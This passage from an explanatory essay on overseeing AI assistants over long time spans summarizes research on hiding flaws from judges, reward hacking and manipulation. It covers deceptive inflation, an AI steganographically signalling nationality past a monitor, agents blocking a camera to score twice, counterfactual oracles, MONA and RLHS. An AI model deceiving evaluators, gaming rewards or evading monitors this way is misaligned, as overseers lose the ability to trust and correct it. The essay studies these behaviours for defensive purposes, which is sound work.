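| Sound lease, short answer | +5 | +2.75 | +0.5 |
| Sound lease, ten pages of proof | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Trap in the lease, disclosed | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Trap in the lease, left out | −10 | +2.75 | +0.5 |

With the trusting judge, the assistant scores higher by leaving out the trap than by disclosing it. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The suspicious judge removes that incentive but creates another. When the lease is sound, the assistant scores higher by giving Mara excessive proof than by giving her the short answer she needed. They call this *overjustification*. If the judge's suspicion is between 20% and about 27%, the assistant does both, and at every level of suspicion it does at least one.

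Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that the same events always produce the same observation. If one policy looks best but isn't, and the truly best policy looks worse, then the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The problem would disappear if the judge knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly from that, but such a judge wouldn't need the record.

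The developer could partly correct the scores by working out what the judge believed. The trusting judge's 2.75 is 85% of one value plus 15% of another. The values could be +5 for an honest short answer and −10 for a hidden trap, but they could also be +2 and +7, which would mean that the judge likes hidden traps. Because honest short answers and hidden traps always look the same, collecting more scores for short answers can't rule out the second possibility. In four toy experiments, training that accounted for the judge's limited view found the best policy three times, while ordinary training never did. In the fourth, a similar ambiguity remained.

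Mara's record is harder to judge than those in the model, where observations depend only on what happened, because the assistant wrote half of her record's messages. Lang and colleagues set aside the case where an AI reports on its own results, such as one that manages someone's savings and assures them that the savings are growing. Smith and colleagues saw a related problem when their AI agents sought approval for flawed computer code. Many approvals rested partly on the agents' statements about how the code would be used, which the agents had no way of knowing. The documents neither confirmed nor contradicted these statements, so the automatic scorer didn't count them as false. Similarly, if the assistant told Mara that shops in her area rarely fail, the stranger might have no way to check.

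Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, think it is unrealistic to assume that a judge assigns a probability to every possible course of events. In their model, the judge thinks in terms of *features*, such as "she checked the figures". The judge's score is calculated by multiplying how much the judge values each feature by how strongly they believe it was present, then adding up the results. The true value is calculated the same way, but using how strongly each feature was actually present.

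Their example is a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developer knows that these viewers believed the hand was holding the ball, their approval is evidence that they value grasping, and the developer can reward grasping instead. In Mara's case, a stranger might rate the assistant highly because it suggested an accountant and the stranger assumed she went. A developer who knew this could reward the assistant when people see an accountant rather than when it mentions one.

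The difficulty is finding out what judges believe. Lang and Forré suggest building the belief model from large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this. They add that a judge can see everything and still misjudge a feature, as someone might read every line of a mathematical proof and be unable to tell whether it is correct. A stranger who read all 450,000 words might likewise be unable to tell patient help from patient pressure, and would still not know what running a shop is like.

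### Four ways to supply context

The developer can give the judge the full record, a sample, a summary, or an interview with Mara:

| Method | Judge's time | What it loses | How the assistant's influence gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 30 hours | Whatever Mara didn't type | The judge reads every argument |
| 15 random conversations | 1.5 hours | Usually all the decisive ones | The judge reads about a twentieth of the arguments |
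| 3,000-word summary | 12 minutes | Tone, and anything the writer thought minor | Through the writer's version of events |
| Two-hour interview | 2 hours, plus Mara's | What she forgot or never noticed | Through Mara |

The full record preserves the most information about the interaction, but it exposes the judge to a year of the assistant's arguments. Wen and colleagues found that such arguments can sway even people who only read them. The developer could remove the assistant's messages, but the judge would still see some of its arguments, because Mara repeats them, and could no longer see what the assistant did.

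With a random sample, the assistant can't choose what the judge sees. But a sampled conversation may make little sense without the earlier ones. *Context Does Matter* (2024) tested this by showing annotators replies about movies with different amounts of the preceding dialogue, which changed how relevant and useful they rated the replies. Without the earlier dialogue, they sometimes couldn't tell whether someone had already mentioned a film.

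The same study also gave annotators a summary in place of the dialogue, and the kind of added context again affected how many replies they called relevant. Whoever writes Mara's summary therefore has some control over the verdict. If the assistant under test writes it, the judge gets a condensed version of the assistant's case. Another AI model would be a safer choice, but it might still write that Mara "realized she had outgrown nursing", because she and the assistant came to describe it that way. Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that their AI-written summaries of groups of conversations weren't always faithful to the originals.

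A short list of facts would carry less of this framing. Hong and colleagues gave 19 automated judges a seven-item profile of each user, including age group, region and how often the person used AI. Every judge got better at predicting which style of reply a user preferred, by about 11 percentage points on average. On average, the profiles didn't help the judges recognize the user's state or needs. Mara's list would have to include her savings, her shifts and her reasons for asking, and somebody would have to collect them.

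Mara is the best source of context. An interview with her takes far less time than 30 hours of reading, and it can cover what happened between conversations, such as the refused transfer, the talk with her sister, and the call to the landlord. But the developer wanted a stranger's judgment because the assistant had spent a year influencing Mara's, and an interview makes the stranger rely on her account. If she has come to see her career as a long wait to escape, she will pick out the bad shifts and leave out the good ones, even without lying.

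The interviewer can reduce this by asking for records other people made at the time, such as bank statements, the hospital's staffing records and the signed lease. These can confirm that Mara had a bad month in March, but not how much she minded. If she tells the judge in December that she had wanted to leave nursing for years, the developer can compare that with the rating of 40 out of 100 she gave in January. But she gave no rating for most of what she might misremember, because nobody knew in January what to ask.

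## What keeps such judgments usable for longer?

A judge who can't assess Mara's whole year might still be able to assess one day of it, so several proposals replace one long judgment with many short ones. Others keep the long judgment but change what the judge sees or when the developer relies on it.

### Trusting tomorrow's self

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, sketch a chain of short judgments. Their report, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is mainly about how to make an AI answer honestly about things its cameras don't show. An appendix assumes that someone has solved this problem and asks how people's judgments could then guide a powerful AI, even on questions that nobody today understands well enough to answer. Applied to Mara, the proposal works like this:

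1. The AI predicts many possible tomorrows, each following from something it could do today.
2. Mara asks it about the Maras in those tomorrows, such as whether they are safe and have eaten, and picks the one she would most trust to decide what happens next. She could also pick someone else, for instance if she thought another person would decide more wisely.
3. The AI predicts whom that second Mara would pick, then whom the third would pick, and so on.
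4. After many links, the AI predicts how much the last person would like each thing it could do today, and does what that person would like best.

Each Mara judges only people very much like herself. By the time the chain reaches a shop, for example, the Mara who judges it may have been visiting shops for months. But even if each of the 365 days is acceptable, the year as a whole can still be one that Mara would have hated in January.

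Christiano and colleagues expect the AI mainly to keep people safe and their options open until they work out what they want. This also leaves the AI less to predict, because it doesn't need to know what distant successors will want. Mara's assistant could help her protect her savings and her nursing license without knowing whether she will ever want a shop. But some options expire, such as a lease that a landlord won't hold until she is sure.

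Christiano and colleagues admit that small errors at each link could send the chain off course. They reply that ordinary life depends on "exactly the same bucket brigade", because people's choices today help determine who will be choosing tomorrow.

The reply works for random errors, which also occur in ordinary life. But in ordinary life nobody searches 100 possible versions of tomorrow for the one Mara likes best. If all 100 are equally good and she misjudges each by a random amount, she will pick the one she overrates most, typically by about 2.5 standard deviations of her error. Christiano and colleagues mention this danger in a footnote, where they suggest trusting a range of successors instead of a single favorite.

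### One advertisement among many

An AI that future people score could manipulate them into being easy to satisfy. Christiano and colleagues therefore want someone who doesn't live in a future to evaluate it. For example, a Mara from a different future would evaluate the one with the shop by asking the AI what it predicts there. The AI would gain nothing by making the shopkeeper easy to please, because she doesn't do the scoring. But the evaluator may not share the preferences of anyone in the future she evaluates, and she is again judging a life she hasn't lived, which the chain was supposed to avoid.

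Some manipulation leaves no trace an evaluator could find. In the report's example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips chooses a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch. Five years later, that person decides through seemingly sound reasoning that paperclips are great and spends their time making them.

Christiano and colleagues' test starts from the moment before the viewer saw the advertisement. The viewer could have watched many other advertisements and had no strong preference among them. In almost all of those futures, the viewer thinks a life of making paperclips is a bad outcome. The AI should go by the average conclusion across futures that looked equally good beforehand, so the one future in which the viewer favors making paperclips has very little weight. The viewer doesn't need to know how the advertisement worked, or even that it had any effect.

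To try this on Mara, a developer could simulate her year with each of 100 assistants she would have been equally happy to use in January. If she ends up wanting a shop with only three of them, including the one under test, that is suspicious, but it could also happen because only those three mentioned that her savings would cover two years of rent. The test also needs an AI that can say what would have happened otherwise, and Christiano and colleagues think this could remain an open problem even if the AI answers honestly.

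They also give a case where the average is wrong. Suppose people can think clearly only in the atmosphere they are adapted to, and slight changes to it slowly drive them mad without obvious symptoms. An AI that imagines many atmospheres will find that people go mad in most of them, so the test will count the mad conclusions as correct. Sleep might affect Mara's judgment in the same way. If 80 of 100 possible shift patterns would leave her exhausted, and she wants to quit when she is exhausted, the average verdict will be that she should quit.

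Christiano and colleagues would let a good argument overrule the average, such as the argument that one set of conditions is closest to those people have always lived in. They don't want to favor whatever would have happened by default, since other manipulators may have shaped the default. The developer would therefore need an independent view of which conditions let Mara think well.

### Unlikely futures and loyal judges

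In a discussion with Christiano, Wei Dai raised two difficulties with the chain. The first is that it may lead to people in very unlikely futures. If each link leads to a tomorrow with a 50% chance of happening, 30 links lead to a future with about a one in a billion chance of happening. Dai doubted that an AI could predict people in such a future, since even an AI that seeks power only needs to understand likely futures.

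Christiano replied that he wants the chain to include only people very similar to those who will actually exist, partly because strange people would be hard to predict. He also expects the AI to reason about them abstractly, without predicting anything specific they would say. Such reasoning might be enough to conclude that a future Mara will be glad to have savings, but probably not that she will be glad to have a shop.

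Dai also asked how the last person in the chain, who is thinking about their own life, could advise the first. The AI could copy the last person and explain the first person's situation to the copy, but the copy would then know that it wasn't in the real world. Christiano would prefer to ask people only what they want for their own future. If the AI can't give them that, it looks for a different path from the start.

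Christiano conceded that the strong form of this probably won't work. Suppose a predicted Mara has fallen in love with a customer in her shop. She realizes that the assistant pushed her out of nursing, but if she complains, it will choose another path and her life with the customer will never happen. So she reports that all is well. Christiano sees a general risk that people will look for signs that a possible future is their own and favor it. The AI could then no longer back out of a bad future, and he doesn't see how to restore that ability without giving up the separation that protects against manipulation.

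He thinks this problem is even worse in many other approaches, including those in which overseers compare their own world with alternatives. For example, an uninfluenced Mara who compares her ward with the other Mara's shop might favor the ward just because it is hers.

Christiano and colleagues present the chain as an illustration, not a finished design, and report no experiments with it. Its most useful idea for Mara's developer may be the modest one of keeping her options open while she decides.

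### Answers that nobody reads

For some questions, a developer can observe uninfluenced people instead of predicting them, by withholding the AI's output. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, build this into an *oracle*, an AI that can only answer questions. Their *counterfactual oracle* follows four steps:

1. Someone asks about a quantity that people can measure later, such as a company's profit, and the oracle answers.
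2. A random process decides whether to hide the answer. This rarely happens, and when it does they call it an *erasure*.
3. After an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the real profit and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. Without an erasure, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down, and only then do people read its answer.

If F is the true profit and o is the oracle's answer, the reward is:

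I × S(F, o)

Here I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a score for accuracy, such as −(F − o)². Only erased answers are scored, so the oracle does best by always predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Published predictions were partly self-fulfilling, because the profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. If a company was going to make 6 and the network published a prediction of 6, the company made 7.8. The network trained only on cases where its prediction was erased instead of published, so it learned to predict the profit without publication, which is 6 in this example. A network rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions could answer 10.5 and be exactly right, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

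Withholding works well for short tasks. If an assistant withholds one restaurant recommendation in 20, the developer can see where the people who didn't get one eat and ask how they liked it. Their answers are real verdicts that the withheld recommendation didn't influence.

It helps much less with Mara's year. If the developer withholds the reply in conversation 150, her view that evening is still influenced by the 149 earlier conversations. The developer learns how one more reply affects her after six months of the assistant's influence. If each reply has a one in 20 chance of being withheld, the chance of withholding ten in a row is about one in ten trillion. The developer could instead withhold every reply from some users for a year, but that is just a trial with a control group.

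Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle could anticipate this, and its prediction would include the effect of people reading the second oracle's answer. Mara would break this rule all the time, because people who get no reply ask again or open another app. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that the safety of such oracles depends on exactly which counterfactual they use and how multiple oracles interact. If two companies hide answers on different days, each company's oracle learns from days when people could read the other's answers.

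The oracle also can't learn from erasures about things that nobody tries without its advice. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, it can learn whether a medical treatment works only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. Similarly, if nurses open shops only when an assistant suggests it, erasures will never show how much nurses enjoy running them.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasure happens only in the AI's planning model, so real users always get their answers. This is more convenient, but the developer then relies on a simulation of people without the AI and loses the real verdicts that made withholding answers attractive.

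### Rating advice after seeing the result

Liang and colleagues keep the assistant's advice but change when the evaluator rates it. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), the evaluator sees a simulated result of the user's decision before giving the rating that the assistant trains on.

An immediate rating depends partly on what the evaluator expects to happen, so the assistant can raise the rating by encouraging false hopes. In RLHS, a model simulates the outcome, and it doesn't need to have read the conversation to do so. The model may be wrong, but the assistant can't bias those errors in its own favor by exaggerating.

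In their shopping study, where people looked for products such as a television with 8K resolution, ratings of the assistant trained on immediate feedback fell once buyers learned what they had bought. Ratings of the hindsight-trained assistant didn't:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
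| How good the choice was (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The assistants' ratings before the result were almost the same, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant. The hindsight-trained assistant was the only one whose early ratings correlated significantly with how well people had chosen. It also did better on general tests of truthfulness, flattery and privacy, although its hindsight training had covered only shopping.

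A television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, but to show the result of leaving nursing, the model would have to simulate a year or more in a shop, and errors would build up over that time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not be enough for decisions with many stages.

The model would also need information about Mara's savings, temperament and reasons, much of which she may have given only to the assistant. If the developer leaves those conversations out, the model has too little information about her, but including them means the assistant can affect the simulated result through what it has led her to believe about herself.

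### Approving each step in advance

When an AI is rewarded for a result, it is also rewarded for the earlier actions that helped bring it about. If Mara's delight in December sets the reward, a remark the AI made in March about a happy shopkeeper earns a share of it, even if nobody noticed the remark. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines *multi-step reward hacking* as a strategy that earns a high reward for unwanted behavior and needs at least two steps to work.

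Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), changes what each action earns:

- Ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards
- MONA: reward now + an approver's forecast of how useful the step will be

The approver gives the forecast without seeing what the step led to. The AI can still carry out long plans, but training teaches it only steps that look sensible to the approver. The reward for the remark in March would depend only on what the approver thought of it in March. The assistant would get no extra reward if the remark prepared Mara to give in three months later.

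Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same supervision for both. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on proper tests that it hadn't seen.

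In the second, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on them using only its summaries. The researchers had set up the task so that nationality perfectly predicted the "right" decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described the same income and expenses as a "very low debt-to-income ratio" for a Welsh applicant and as leaving "very little disposable income" for an English one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed this. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions. An assistant that is rewarded for what Mara decides in December might similarly learn to describe her shifts a little more gloomily all year.

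The third setting was a simple grid with two boxes. An agent had to push one into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected this. Agents trained to look further ahead learned to block the camera and score with both boxes, while an agent that looked only one step ahead didn't. When the approver's forecasts were less accurate, agents had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but there was still a range of how far they could look ahead and do it without cheating.

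These results put MONA at odds with judging in hindsight. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model finished the loan task, the trained model went back to signaling nationality through its tone. They name RLHS and argue that judging steps in advance is safer for future AI that people can't fully understand. But they also say that MONA can't prevent a single flattering or false reply that the approver likes, which is the problem RLHS addresses. Hindsight therefore seems better for choosing a television, and advance approval for a year of conversation, where the assistant has time to influence the person's later judgments.

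MONA removes the reward for planning, but a small bias can still add up over a year without any plan, and MONA's short tests wouldn't reveal this. If the approver slightly prefers encouraging replies, the assistant could, in all 300 conversations, nudge Mara toward leaving without ever looking beyond its next reply.

Better forecasts could also make things worse. Farquhar and colleagues consider asking a prediction market, where traders bet on how things will turn out, but warn that traders might spot a hidden trick and bet that it will work. If traders bet on whether Mara will be satisfied in December, the price might rise when the assistant starts wearing her down. The safest approver predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves only steps that would help them do so. This rules out good ideas they wouldn't have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback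 in principle, but in early 2025 they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because the risks were still limited.

### Taking a break from the assistant

*Re-anchoring* means correcting a simulator with fresh data from the real person. In the earlier example where existing error grew by 5% per step, a simulated Mara could be completely wrong by step 37. If the developer could reset the error to zero every ten steps, it would never exceed 0.13.

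However, the fresh data come from a Mara who has been using the assistant, because no version of her lived those months without it. The developer could have her stop using it for two weeks before each correction, so that some of the influence wears off. Suppose the assistant adds 2 points a month to her wish to leave, and each monthly break removes half of what has built up. The influence left after each break then levels off at 2 points. If breaks remove nothing, the influence reaches 24 points after a year, and every correction makes the simulator more like the influenced Mara it was supposed to replace.

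A break won't undo Mara's beliefs about shops or a signed lease, so the developer should first correct the simulator with events the assistant didn't cause, such as a ward closure. The developer should be more careful about using her opinions to correct it.

### Comparing groups

A developer can avoid simulating Mara by comparing nurses who use the assistant with similar nurses who use the plain assistant. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a small version of this for questions where success is hard to measure without a comparison. If an oracle picks a research project to fund, they would also fund one chosen at random and reward the oracle for how much better its pick does than the random one.

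The comparison can last as long as people stay in the trial, without prediction error building up. But it measures the assistant's overall effect, not its effect on Mara. If 400 nurses have 300 conversations each, the developer gets one difference between group averages from 120,000 conversations, and little idea which replies to change. The result also takes a year to arrive, by which time the company may have replaced the assistant.

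A comparison group may be more useful for checking a simulator. Nurses with the plain assistant can answer questions every month, and the assistant under test has never influenced them. If the simulator predicts that their average wish to leave will be 45 and it turns out to be 52, the developer can correct the simulator's average, but only the average, without introducing the tested assistant's influence.

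### Declining to judge

The developer can also refuse to use a verdict when the simulated Maras disagree too much. Suppose the rule requires at least a 90% chance of one answer. Mara concludes that she should leave if her wish is above 50 when the developer asks. Natural drift averages zero, and its standard deviation is 10 points after a year and grows with the square root of time. If she starts at 45, the developer can predict her answer for about 8 weeks before the chance falls below 90%. If she starts at 40, the limit is about 32 weeks, and at 30 it is nearly two and a half years. Doubling her distance from 50 makes the prediction last four times as long.

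This works only if the simulated spread matches the real one, and digital twins tend to vary less than people do. If the simulated spread is half the real one, the developer will trust the prediction for Mara at 40 for about 127 weeks instead of 32. Comparing the simulated spread with that of real nurses who use the plain assistant would reveal the mistake.

Christiano and colleagues let people abstain in a related task, labeling data to train an AI. A second AI points out how a person's label might be wrong, and the person can decline to judge as long as enough confident labels remain. Christiano and colleagues also note that a sophisticated AI may be able to make someone uncertain about anything. Mara's assistant could benefit from doing this. If it loses 10 points for a bad verdict and none when there is no verdict, it gains by making a bad case look unclear. The developer should therefore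 decide which questions to judge from what the simulator predicted in January, before the assistant could affect the answer.

Even then, abstention leaves the assistant unjudged when people are nearly undecided, and those people may be the easiest to sway.

### How far each method reaches

The horizons below are rough estimates, because the experiments with these methods covered only short tasks.

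| Method | Usable horizon | Data needed | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of daily judgments | A day per link; unknown for the whole chain | Honest AI predictions of many possible futures | Errors add up, and judges may favor their own future |
| Withheld outputs | One question or task | Randomly withheld answers and measurable results | Earlier influence remains |
| Hindsight simulation | One decision with a clear result | A simulated result for each decision | Long simulations go wrong, and the AI can prepare the ground |
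| Approval in advance | One step at a time, for as long as small biases stay small | A forecast for every step | Flattery within a step, and biases that repeat |
| Breaks with re-anchoring | Weeks or months, if influence wears off | New answers from the person after each break | Beliefs and commitments outlast the break |
| Comparison groups | As long as the trial lasts | Hundreds of people in each group | Says little about any one person |
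| Abstention | Weeks for the nearly undecided, years for the settled | A simulator with a realistic spread | No verdict where influence may be easiest |
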